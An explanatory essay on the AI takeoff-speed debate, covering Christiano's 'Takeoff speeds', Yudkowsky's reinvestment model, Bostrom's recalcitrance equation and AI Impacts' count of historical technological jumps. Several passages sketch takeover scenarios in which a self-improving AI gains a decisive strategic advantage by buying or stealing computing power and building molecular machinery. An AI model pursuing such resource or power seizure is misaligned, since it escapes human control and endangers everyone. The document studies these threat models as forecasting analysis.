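# The arguments behind Paul Christiano's "Takeoff speeds": the FOOM debate, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and AI Impacts

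## What Christiano's 2018 essay claimed and what it was answering

In an intelligence explosion, machines design more intelligent machines, which then design still more intelligent ones. The statistician I. J. Good (1965) introduced the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and people who accept some version of it have long disagreed about how it would begin. Some expect the world to look fairly normal until one AI system quickly overtakes everything else, while others expect weaker AI systems to have upended the economy well before then. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), argued for gradual change in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). His essay responded to a dispute that had been running for ten years.

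### Good's argument and what it left open

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made his argument in a few sentences. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, it could design a better machine than people can. The process could repeat, human intelligence "would be left far behind", and people would never need to invent anything again.

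Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He also added the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Some later quotations drop this condition, but the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge includes it in *Technological Singularity* (1993).

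Good's argument depends on quantities he never estimated. Each round of redesign might take a weekend or a decade, and the improvement might be large or small. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) notes that many people have since questioned the conclusion Good considered unquestionable. Yudkowsky treats the open problem as measuring how much more ability a system gains when it uses its ability to improve itself.

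Good's argument also leaves out the period when machines beat people at some tasks and fail at others, because he begins with a machine that already beats everyone at everything. He therefore doesn't consider how those earlier machines would have changed the world. Christiano's essay is about that period.

### The dispute over takeoff

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability, or modest economic effect, to vastly greater ability or effect. The AI in question is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. A fast takeoff, also called a hard takeoff or FOOM, is so abrupt that the decisive AI system appears before weaker ones have transformed the world.

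People who expect a fast takeoff often expect a local one too, in which a single project or system outgrows the rest of the world. It would hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate everyone else. The mechanism they usually propose is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own abilities and each gain helps produce the next.

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project could outgrow the world in this way. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual revolution like the agricultural or industrial ones, in which many people build on each other's inventions. Christiano later regarded Hanson as the central example of a slow-takeoff thinker, though he disagreed with many of Hanson's more detailed claims and thought they distracted from the best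 argument.

Yudkowsky distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general economic speedup, because an economy can speed up enormously without any mind becoming smarter than a human. His example is a 1998 model by Hanson in which computers run emulations of scanned human brains and so replace skilled labour. World output in that model doubles on a timescale of months, yet no agent in it is more intelligent than an existing person. Christiano expects both an intelligence explosion and an economic speedup, and his claim is about how they overlap in time.

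### The claim and its measure

Christiano published the essay on his blog, The Sideways View, on 24 February 2018. He thought believers in slow and fast takeoff mostly agreed about what a superintelligent AI could do once it existed, but disagreed about what would happen before then. He expected weaker systems to have already transformed the world by that point, whereas believers in fast takeoff thought something would make weaker systems radically less useful.

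Christiano used world output to make the disagreement precise. He called a takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, and so on.

At a steady growth rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. With 3% growth, a fair figure for the recent world economy, that gives 0.693 / 0.0296, or a little over 23 years. The other rates that matter for the essay follow from the same formula:

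| Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years |
| 9% | 8 years |
| 19% | 4 years |
| 41% | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |
| 3000% | about 10 weeks |

The word "complete" in the definition means that the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. Without this requirement, every takeoff would meet the definition. If output doubles during 2040, for example, it has also at least doubled over the four years ending with 2040, provided the economy did not shrink over the other three.

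Even so, a "slow" takeoff can take only a few years. Suppose growth runs at 3% for decades, then at 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% in successive years, and then reaches 100%. Output multiplies by about 2.2 over the four intermediate years, so this counts as a slow takeoff, even though the world goes from ordinary growth to doubling its output in a single year within five years.

Christiano suggested, as an illustration, that very powerful AI might bring 50% growth years, rather than months or decades, before incredibly powerful AI brought 100%. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines "slow" and "fast" takeoff differently. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Bostrom's slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate for Bostrom. Christiano's measure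 also doesn't depend on identifying when AI reaches human level, which is hard to define.

Christiano was not certain that takeoff would be slow, and later put the chance of world output doubling in one year, with no four-year doubling before it, at around 30%.

Yudkowsky thought the measure misdescribed what he believed. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a transcript in which he answers the essay passage by passage and then argues with Christiano. He wrote there that he mainly expects growth to stay at 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", without the economy ever growing at 3000% a year. The measure can still classify his view. If an AI consuming the solar system within days counts as a one-year doubling, he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before it. But he thinks world output is a bad gauge of approaching danger, because it would stay on trend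 until an event took it off the trend altogether.

If he is right about that, growth figures can settle the dispute before the catastrophe only in Christiano's favor. Ordinary growth today fits what both men expect. Four years of growth near 19% a year would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky, but the evidence against Christiano would appear only when the catastrophe happened.

### Why "slow" means a larger effect sooner

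In Christiano's slow takeoff, AI has changed the world more by the time superintelligence is close than it has in a fast takeoff. Weaker systems are already doing a great deal of work, so economic growth passes through 30% a year on its way from 3% to 3000%. In a fast takeoff, growth skips that stage. People hearing "slow takeoff" tend to picture nearly the opposite, either AI that matters less or decades in which institutions can adapt at leisure.

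Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. The comparison works if both scenarios are lined up at the arrival of superintelligence, but nobody knows that date, and it depends on how hard intelligence is to scale up. He said that people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect the big effects to come later, counting from today. A later post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, suggests the opposite. In a smooth takeoff, AI contributes to AI development throughout, so the end may well come earlier than if nobody seriously applied AI to the task until the last stage. Neither guess about timing affects the order of events, which is what Christiano's criterion measures.

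Planning for AGI depends on what the world will be like when it arrives. Christiano pictured people making decisions about AGI in a world "where everything is already going crazy". He thought others were planning for a world much like 2018, except that somebody is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In a slow takeoff, the coming change would be obvious, and researchers would have some time to try different approaches to safety and governments some time to respond. But he warned that all of this would fit into a few years of very rapid change, and that people could easily fail if they hadn't prepared.

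### The core argument

Christiano's positive case has two premises. The first is that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one. As he put it more bluntly, "it's easier to build a crappier version of something." The second is that the slightly worse AI would itself transform the world, adding almost as much to economic growth and military power as the more intelligent one would.

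Christiano based his claim that a worse AI comes first on how engineering generally works. Many people will be trying to build powerful AI. Most things are easier to do slightly badly than to do well, and builders can usually choose whether the early version falls short by costing more, running slower, breaking more often or covering fewer tasks. If an inferior version is easier to make and almost as valuable, somebody will make it before anybody makes the better one. Christiano thought the historical record mostly fit this pattern. He named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception and gave physical reasons for it, including the large difference in energy density between chemical and nuclear explosives and the large minimum scale of a chain reaction.

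The claim that the worse AI would have almost as much effect is the easier of the two to dispute. Chimpanzees differ little from humans biologically but have nothing like a human economy, and Christiano considered this the best argument for a fast takeoff. He answered that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will be working to make AI useful.

In much of the essay, Christiano replies to other arguments for fast takeoff, often by arguing that a weaker system would come first. Before AGI improves itself recursively, a weaker AGI will have been improving itself more slowly. AGI may be much quicker to put to work than earlier AI, but a weaker AGI will be somewhere between the two in how quickly it can be put to work. Scaling up a trained model may produce a leap, but someone will have trained a weaker model first. Christiano responds to the suggestion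 that AGI depends on some missing "secret sauce" mostly by asking why anyone should think so.

The argument implies that a worse version comes first, but not how long before. Yudkowsky agreed that precursors nearly always exist but denied that this helps. He wrote that there was a nuclear pile that almost reached a self-sustaining reaction before the first one that did, but it existed one hour earlier. For a complete four-year doubling, Christiano needs the weaker AI to arrive years ahead and spread through the economy in that time. His estimate of a gap of years is a separate judgement, which someone could reject while accepting that a worse version always comes first.

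### The sources the essay names

Christiano said near the start that he thought an intelligence explosion was very likely. He disagreed with many of the claims and assumptions in Yudkowsky's 2013 report, but not with its central thesis or most of its arguments. He accepted Good's feedback loop but expected it to operate at a lower speed, with visible results, before it produced anything overwhelming.

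Christiano then pointed readers to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), published one day earlier, on 23 February. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity, or sudden advance, by how many years of earlier progress it equals. The group judged large discontinuities rare in technology generally and found no compelling reason to expect one near AGI, but called the matter an open question.

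Christiano started AI Impacts, one of the sources he cites, with Katja Grace in 2014. The group grew out of an experiment in comparing charitable causes through structured arguments, and turned to AI after finding that people had done little to research or document the considerations involved. It was based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which published Yudkowsky's report, so it had ties to both sides of the dispute.

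Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, announced the page on the day Christiano's essay came out and wrote that he "had basically the same idea at the same time". Their agreement should count for less than agreement between strangers. This doesn't apply to the historical cases that AI Impacts collected, which anyone can check. Grace also thought she was probably missing something, because many people who had thought about the question gave local takeoff a substantial probability. Christiano similarly suspected that his list omitted or misstated the real reasons for believing in fast takeoff.

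The main events of the argument, in order:

- 1965: Good publishes his paper on the ultraintelligent machine.
- 2008: Late in the year Hanson and Yudkowsky debate on the blog Overcoming Bias.
- 2011: In June they argue the question again in person, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, as Dai and Crowley record in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.
- 2013: Yudkowsky publishes *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. A book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, brings together the blog posts, a transcript of the 2011 debate and the new report.
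- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, whose fourth chapter deals with the speed of takeoff. Grace and Christiano start AI Impacts.
- 2015: On 2 February AI Impacts (2015) puts up the first version of its collection of sudden jumps in technology.
- 2018: AI Impacts' page on AGI appears on 23 February, and Christiano's essay on 24 February.
- 2020: In April Grace reports that AI Impacts has extended its historical search to 37 technological trends.

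## Two models of self-improvement: Yudkowsky in 2013 and Bostrom in 2014

Good never estimated how much a machine gains from each round of redesign. After the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky and Bostrom each tried to work out what such an estimate would need to include. Yudkowsky treated self-improvement as an investment and asked about the rate of return. Bostrom divided the effort going into a machine by the difficulty of improving it.

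### The Chicago reactor and k

Yudkowsky calls the gains from self-improvement "returns on cognitive reinvestment". To show why the size of the return matters, he starts with the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team ran at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. He says he chose it as a simple example, not as an argument by analogy.

A neutron that hits a uranium atom can split it, releasing more neutrons, which may split more atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. If k is 0.9, a thousand neutrons lead to 900, then 810, and the reaction dies away. If k is above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. Fermi's team raised k by pulling a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in six-inch steps, and after each step the neutron level rose and then leveled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another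 twelve inches, and the level kept climbing, as he had predicted.

At that point k was 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later, enough time for 14 doublings, or about a 16,000-fold increase.

The reaction was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, when fission products decay. Counting only the prompt neutrons, which come from the fission itself, k was 0.9946, so the reaction could not have grown without the late ones. If every neutron had been prompt, the same k of 1.0006 would have doubled the neutron level every tenth of a second. Doubling at that k takes about 1,155 rounds either way (ln 2 / ln 1.0006), so the difference in speed comes entirely from the length of a round. The speed of an intelligence explosion would likewise depend on both the return per round and the length of a round.

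Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate that the pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Yudkowsky thinks nobody understands cognitive algorithms well enough to make such a precise prediction, and he hopes only to learn whether k for a self-improving AI is below 1, slightly above 1 or far above 1.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

With k below 1, self-improvement dies out. The argument for this case is that many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in performance. An AI that put *w* units of work into improving itself would then gain log(*w*), and reinvesting that gain would give log(*w* + log(*w*)). If *w* is 1,000, the first gain is 6.908 (using natural logarithms), reinvesting it raises it only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In this case, engineers might build a copy of the mathematician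 John von Neumann, but millions of copies would achieve little more than one, and employing people would be cheaper.

Yudkowsky calls the middle case "intelligence combustion". The world economy already behaves as though k were slightly above 1, because people reinvest what they discover and growth stays roughly exponential. AIs would join this process, doing a small part of the work at first, and no single AI would account for more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science. Growth would speed up gradually, perhaps until world output was doubling in somewhere between a month and a year. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed the description was fair.

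In the explosion case, k is far above 1 and the rounds are short. People have built on the gains from farming, science and computers but could not enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could also improve its own hardware and algorithms. In this scenario, the first AI to get sustained returns rewrites its software, or buys or steals computing power, without waiting for new chip factories. By the time those gains run out, it can predict the structure of proteins, and it orders custom proteins from online laboratories to start building molecular machinery.

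A specialized program that did not improve itself has since achieved one step of that scenario. By 2021, AlphaFold 2, from the AI company DeepMind, could predict protein structures well enough to begin replacing other methods. Christiano would expect a more limited system to get there first. But when the two argued that year, Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaFold 2 had had little effect outside the laboratory, which is what he would expect of precursors.

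Yudkowsky never calculated k for AI. He posed it as an open problem and suggested writing each position as explicit curves of ability gained against effort spent, saying which curves history rules out, and turning the rest into a probability distribution. He thought this would take at least a doctoral thesis and would yield a handful of crude yes-or-no answers. He already believed that history rules out most regular curves that don't lead to a fast takeoff. In a footnote he admitted that if a trustworthy-looking model gave the opposite result, he would probably expect to find a problem in the model.

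### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky relies most on the growth of the human brain for historical evidence. He argues that if every gain in intelligence had required ten times the resources of the one before, human ancestors should have stalled. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, so whatever else had to change over some five million years, human intelligence did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size.

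He gets a further clue from the brain's share of the body's energy, which is about 20%. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19%. If more thinking had stopped being worth much, the spare energy would have gone to other uses and the species' brains would have shrunk. The brains of human ancestors grew instead, so extra thinking was still worth the energy it used.

In the fossil record, it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from there to *Homo sapiens*, which doesn't look like steeply rising difficulty. These intervals could depend on which fossils have names, but Yudkowsky answers that brain size plotted against time also looks like a straight line or curves slightly upward. He also argues that if returns fell off sharply, other species should have nearly caught up with humans, just as none of the millions of poisonous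 species has left the others far behind.

Yudkowsky accepts that selection on brains probably became more intense in the later steps, but he thinks the mathematics of mutation limits how much this can explain. In a population of *N*, a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has roughly a 2*s* chance of spreading to the whole population, and doing so takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, that is a 6% chance and 875 generations. If the advantage drops to 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time needed grows to about 8,750 generations. So if improvements to the brain had begun to bring much smaller benefits, brain evolution would have nearly stopped. He concedes one exception, which is that if mates competed for even slightly cleverer partners, small gains in ability could have brought large gains in offspring. An AI would get no such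 bonus.

Yudkowsky applies this to AI with one change, which is that the AI itself supplies the effort. Natural selection put fairly steady pressure on the brain from outside, whereas a self-improving AI puts more into improving itself as it gets smarter, so progress that was steady under evolution becomes faster and faster. A system too weak to make worthwhile changes to itself gets stuck, and one strong enough takes off. He expects the range of ability between these outcomes to be narrow.

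The inference from evolution to engineering is the weakest part of this argument. Yudkowsky argues that intelligence should be easier for engineers to improve than it was for natural selection, because engineers can plan ahead. But he allows that this advantage could shrink along the way, with the early steps far easier than they were for evolution and the last ones only slightly easier. There is also a selection effect, since we could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved.

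Christiano's reply deals with another part of the same history, how much more humans can do than chimpanzees. Natural selection acts on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to later generations, so the ability to build up science and technology was nearly a side effect. As Christiano puts it, "Evolution changes continuously on the narrow metric it is optimizing", but other traits can change very fast. He expects AI's usefulness to rise more steadily because developers will be aiming for it.

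He also thinks there is a limit to how much anyone should learn from the human case. Suppose someone who expects smooth progress in AI would have given, say, a one-in-four chance beforehand to evolution producing a leap for Christiano's reason. Then the leap was at least a quarter as likely on that view as on any other, so observing it can shift the odds against smooth progress by a factor of four at most.

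Christiano rejects the inference that AI systems just short of the decisive one will be as useless as chimpanzees. This does not refute Yudkowsky's claim that returns on intelligence held up during human evolution, but Christiano has little need to refute it, as he expects an intelligence explosion himself.

In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He said Christiano was noting that evolution differed from engineering and then returning to smoothness as the default. Yudkowsky thought the human case was still evidence about intelligence itself. Natural selection works by adding a limited number of genes. The genes that separate humans from chimpanzees were useful for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals, but the resulting brain could also build nuclear plants. In his view, a small change in design can therefore produce a huge range of abilities at once,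 and AI developers could come across such a change too.

He conceded that progress should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for generality. He also conceded that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, had gained a broad but shallow competence by a route evolution hadn't taken.

Yudkowsky's answer gives good reason to think that some small changes have enormous effects. It doesn't show that developers will find one before shallower systems have been used in the economy for years, which is what he and Christiano disagree about.

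### Bostrom's three speeds and his equation

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how long it will take to get from a machine with human-level general intelligence to one that is radically superintelligent. Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), written for an online reading group, summarizes the chapter. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or longer, fast if it takes days at most, and moderate if it falls in between.

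Bostrom measures takeoff by how long machine intelligence takes to grow from human level to superintelligence, whereas Christiano measures it by the growth of world output. The same events can therefore be a fast takeoff by Bostrom's definition and a slow one by Christiano's. This would happen if AI systems below human level doubled world output over four years, and one of their successors then went from human level to superintelligence in a weekend.

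Bostrom models the growth like this:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. For instance, Bostrom thinks organizations have high recalcitrance because people put vast effort into improving them, but the world becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year.

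Bostrom gives several reasons why AI might be easier to improve. One last insight could make a nearly finished system work. A machine that can read could take in the whole internet, and a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. He also thinks people may fail to notice progress in systems below human level, because all of them look stupid. Brundage (2015) reports in *Taking superintelligence seriously* that Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that a village idiot is closer in intelligence to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence. An AI might therefore look dim for years and then pass through the human range quickly.

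Bostrom also expects optimization power to rise. Human-level AI would attract money and researchers, and the system would later reach crossover, the point after which its improvement comes mainly from its own work. Each gain in intelligence would then add to the optimization power behind the next one. Since he expects recalcitrance to stay steady or fall meanwhile, he concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, though he writes that a slow one "cannot be excluded".

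Ordinary feedback falls far short of crossover, as Grace shows with a rough example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and Google makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. To get near crossover, Google would have to supply almost everything its employees depend on, including organizing their thoughts and driving their cars, and improve all of it at once.

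### How much depends on recalcitrance

A worked example shows how far the equation gets on its own. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Let the outside world's effort be 1 and the system's own effort be equal to its intelligence, *I*, so that crossover comes at *I* = 1. Let recalcitrance, *R*, be 2 years at that point. The equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (1 + *I*)/*R*, and the time the system needs to become a hundred times as intelligent depends on what happens to *R*:

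| Recalcitrance after crossover | *R* in years | Time from *I* = 1 to *I* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 2 | 7.8 years |
| Falls as intelligence rises | 2/*I* | 1.4 years |
| Rises with intelligence | 2*I* | 190 years |

With constant recalcitrance, the time is 2 ln(101/2) years and growth is close to exponential. With falling recalcitrance, the formula gives infinite intelligence shortly after intelligence reaches 100, so it must stop applying to any real system before then. With rising recalcitrance, growth settles at about half a unit a year, because the problem gets harder as fast as the system gets more capable.

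By Bostrom's definitions, the first two results are moderate takeoffs and the last is a slow one. None is fast, but only because the example sets *R* at 2 years at crossover. If *R* is 2 days instead, the same three cases take about 8 days, a day and a half, and six months. We therefore can't use the equation to predict the speed of takeoff unless we know both how large recalcitrance is and how it is changing.

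Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, objects that Bostrom gives no units for any of these quantities, and he too derives linear growth when recalcitrance rises along with intelligence. He wrongly adds that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. In the chapter, Bostrom predicts diminishing returns for several ways of raising intelligence. Benthall also argues that a system can't get much better at prediction just by rewriting itself, because it needs faster hardware and better data from outside. That would limit an isolated machine, but Bostrom's AI buys hardware and reads the internet.

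The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, suspected that AI research could one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity. He noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people and aren't superintelligent. Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument is some evidence against a wall below the human level. Above that level, he says only that he knows of no reason the difficulty would rise sharply just after machines match people, and that human minds seem far from the best possible design.

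### Grace's objections and forecasts from 2026

Grace didn't think Bostrom's argument worked. In October 2014 she rewrote it as ten steps, adding the assumptions it seemed to need, and asked readers whether her version was fair. She thought the most controversial step was the claim that either, before crossover, the ratio of effort to recalcitrance is already high enough for explosive growth, or crossover is close.

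She first questioned the supply of unused resources. If a human-level AI could learn a great deal by reading the internet, she asked, why hadn't its developers already had it read most of the internet while it was still stupid? Likewise, if extra computing power is cheap and helpful, a project will probably have bought plenty before its system reaches human level. A project can also make each of these gains only once. Christiano used much the same reasoning in 2018 when he argued that a weaker system would come first and make the early gains.

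Events have supported Grace's view, at least on text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a huge quantity of web pages and books, yet Yudkowsky still judged it less smart and less deeply general than a chimpanzee.

One commenter replied to Grace that weaker systems might be unable to use such resources, so the ability to use them would arrive suddenly, but admitted that this suddenness would need explaining. Another said that a machine that already had speed, memory and hardware would be superhuman as soon as the quality of its thinking matched a person's. That may be right, but on this account much of the progress happens before the point from which Bostrom measures takeoff, when weaker systems could already be changing the world.

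Grace also found little support for low recalcitrance in AI algorithms. Two of the three arguments she counted explain only why people might fail to notice fast progress, not why they should expect it. The third, that a single insight might be missing, could apply to any project, and she thought large examples were rare.

Bostrom's argument for a fast takeoff then depends mostly on growth in optimization power. Grace agreed that effort would increase once people became excited about human-level AI. But she saw nothing in the chapter showing that one project would grow until it rivaled the whole world's contribution to its progress, which is what crossover requires. Effort on all sorts of projects often increases without that happening. She wanted figures for how much the effort would grow and where crossover lay, which Bostrom did not give.

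She began looking at the evidence by comparing government funding for renewable energy, which rose sharply around 1980, with measures of progress in the technology. She found surprisingly little relationship, and some of the progress curves were almost straight. This is only one example, which she hadn't examined deeply, and funding for renewable energy is a poor proxy for an AI improving itself. Still, it is evidence against assuming that a surge of interest quickly produces a surge of progress.

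Forecasters now try to date a related milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a colleague's forecast moved by a similar amount. In the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the dates moved slightly earlier again, and the forecasters were somewhat more confident. These forecasts don't supply the figures Grace wanted, because a company could use AI for all its programming and still depend on people and the outside world for most of its progress.

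## AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts counted how often technologies of any kind had jumped ahead of their past progress, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom had reasoned about how a self-improving machine would work. If jumps are rare, anyone who expects one near AGI needs a reason to think AGI is different. Christiano relied on the same history when he wrote that people usually build a worse version first.

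### How the group measured a jump

AI Impacts describes its method in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a page it last revised substantially in April 2020. The researchers started from inventions that sounded like leaps, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and offered bounties for suggestions. For each invention, they chose something measurable, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day, and gathered historical figures. They then fitted a trend to past progress, usually a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each new record represented.

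In the group's own example, the last record was 600 units, five years ago, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new invention now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would normally have taken 100 years and took only 5, so this is a 95-year jump:

size of jump = (new record − old record) / past progress per year − years since the old record

AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress and large if it is worth at least 100. Finally, it uses judgement to decide whether the jump is robust. It counts as robust only if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record falls well outside any plausible continuation of it.

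The size of a jump, measured in years of progress, can depend heavily on the curve used for the earlier trend. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from roughly half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its strength. Nuclear weapons then reached around 4,500 times its strength, as Grace recounts in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). In an early post on the project, Grace (2015) counted fewer than two doublings in 1,100 years, then more than eleven at once, which she put at about 6,000 years of progress. The group's later figure is about 7,000. Against a straight-line trend, the bomb would have been about three million years early.

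### The count in April 2020

By April 2020, the group had looked at 38 trends in about 21 areas. (Grace's post opens with 37 and sums up with 38.) It had found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and they came from ten events:

| Year | Event | Measure | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | tallest structure | over 1,000 |
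| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | first transatlantic telegraph | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | second transatlantic telegraph | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | first non-stop transatlantic flight | speed of a military payload | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | longest bridge span | over 100 |
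| 1945 | nuclear weapons | explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | first intercontinental missile | speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| 1987 | a new ceramic superconductor | highest working temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump, and on average such jumps supplied 14% of a trend's total progress. These rates are a loose upper bound for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. But they followed some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. Grace expected errors in the details, but said she would be surprised if the list of robust events gained or lost more than three entries.

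The search led Grace to think that jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not that common. She had taken the difficulty of finding good cases as a sign that there were few, but the group later kept finding jumps where nobody was particularly looking for them.

A technology's fame was a poor guide to whether it had caused a jump. Penicillin caused no jump in American syphilis deaths, and Whitney's cotton gin probably caused only a moderate one, in a noisy trend with dubious data. Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those a jump coincided with such a change. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and after the 1987 discovery it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. She called the pattern a quick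 observation that someone should check. If it holds for AI, a jump would be a reason to expect more fast progress afterwards.

### Jumps in the things people cared about

Since Christiano expects smooth progress only in whatever developers are trying to improve, it matters which measures jumped.

AI Impacts separated product features, such as the size of a ship, from measures of product performance, which are closer to the purpose of the activity, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day. Of 16 product features, 13 (81%) had a jump of at least ten years, and 11 had a large one. Of six performance measures, two (33%) had a jump, and none had a large one.

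This is what Christiano would predict, but six trends is a small sample. If features and performance were equally prone to jumps, a split this lopsided would still occur about one time in twenty. The count of zero large jumps also seems to omit two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788. Each appears to be a jump of over a thousand years of progress, though this may only reflect missing records. Grace also pointed out that features may be easier to measure, which would make their jumps easier to find.

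Isambard Kingdom Brunel's ship the *Great Eastern* was a large jump in size without a matching gain in usefulness. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its cargo holds and ran it at a loss for years. Apparently nobody built a larger ship for another forty years.

The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump also depends heavily on which curve is used for the earlier trend. AI Impacts had no full record of the largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's biggest warships as a stand-in. Measured against straight lines and exponentials, the warships' tonnage jumped at least ten years ahead of the trend eleven times, and their displacement did so six times. The figures fit a hyperbola more closely, a curve that accelerates so fast it would reach infinity on a definite date, here in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the warships show no jumps,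 and the *Great Eastern* is 11 or 13 years ahead instead of about 400.

Christiano expects economic growth to accelerate hyperbolically too, so AI progress that looks like a series of jumps compared with an exponential trend might fit his prediction. That makes his view harder to test unless he specifies the growth curve he expects in advance.

### What the group had in February 2018

Christiano wrote his essay before any of the 2020 figures existed. At the start of 2015, the project had found two large jumps, nuclear weapons and superconductors, and Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported on the bounties for finding more. On the AGI page that Christiano linked to, AI Impacts reports about five verified jumps of over ten years' progress, including rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes, as well as several likely ones, and calls the base rate "extremely low".

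Christiano was writing when the historical record looked smoother than it did two years later. The later figures come from hand-picked trends, so they don't give a true base rate either. But Grace's estimate moved towards more jumps, so Christiano's appeal to history should be a little less persuasive.

Most of the AGI page consists of arguments for a jump, each with a reply. One argument is that steady technical progress can still bring a sudden change in value, as when boats become good enough to reach the next island. AI Impacts replies with a hypothetical example in which today's guns fire at 100 metres per second, and a gun that fires at just over 500 is a hundred times as useful as one that fires at just under 500. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. If they do, bullet speed jumps but value for money doesn't, because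 the gun is much more expensive as well as much better.

"Takeoff speeds" uses the same reasoning. Some people expect AI to take off when it becomes universal, meaning roughly that it can go on learning anything given enough time. Christiano replied that if universality is so valuable, designers will accept higher costs or slower systems to get it as early as possible, so the first universal systems will be weak. He also argued that if a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, someone else could almost certainly have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a less powerful AI that still transformed the world, and profited from it in the meantime.

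Some people suspect that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, so finding it would bring AGI all at once. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps have been rare. In "Takeoff speeds", Christiano likewise answered the "secret sauce" argument by saying that history offers few examples. AI Impacts added that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, might already be the algorithm, with mostly hardware left to add.

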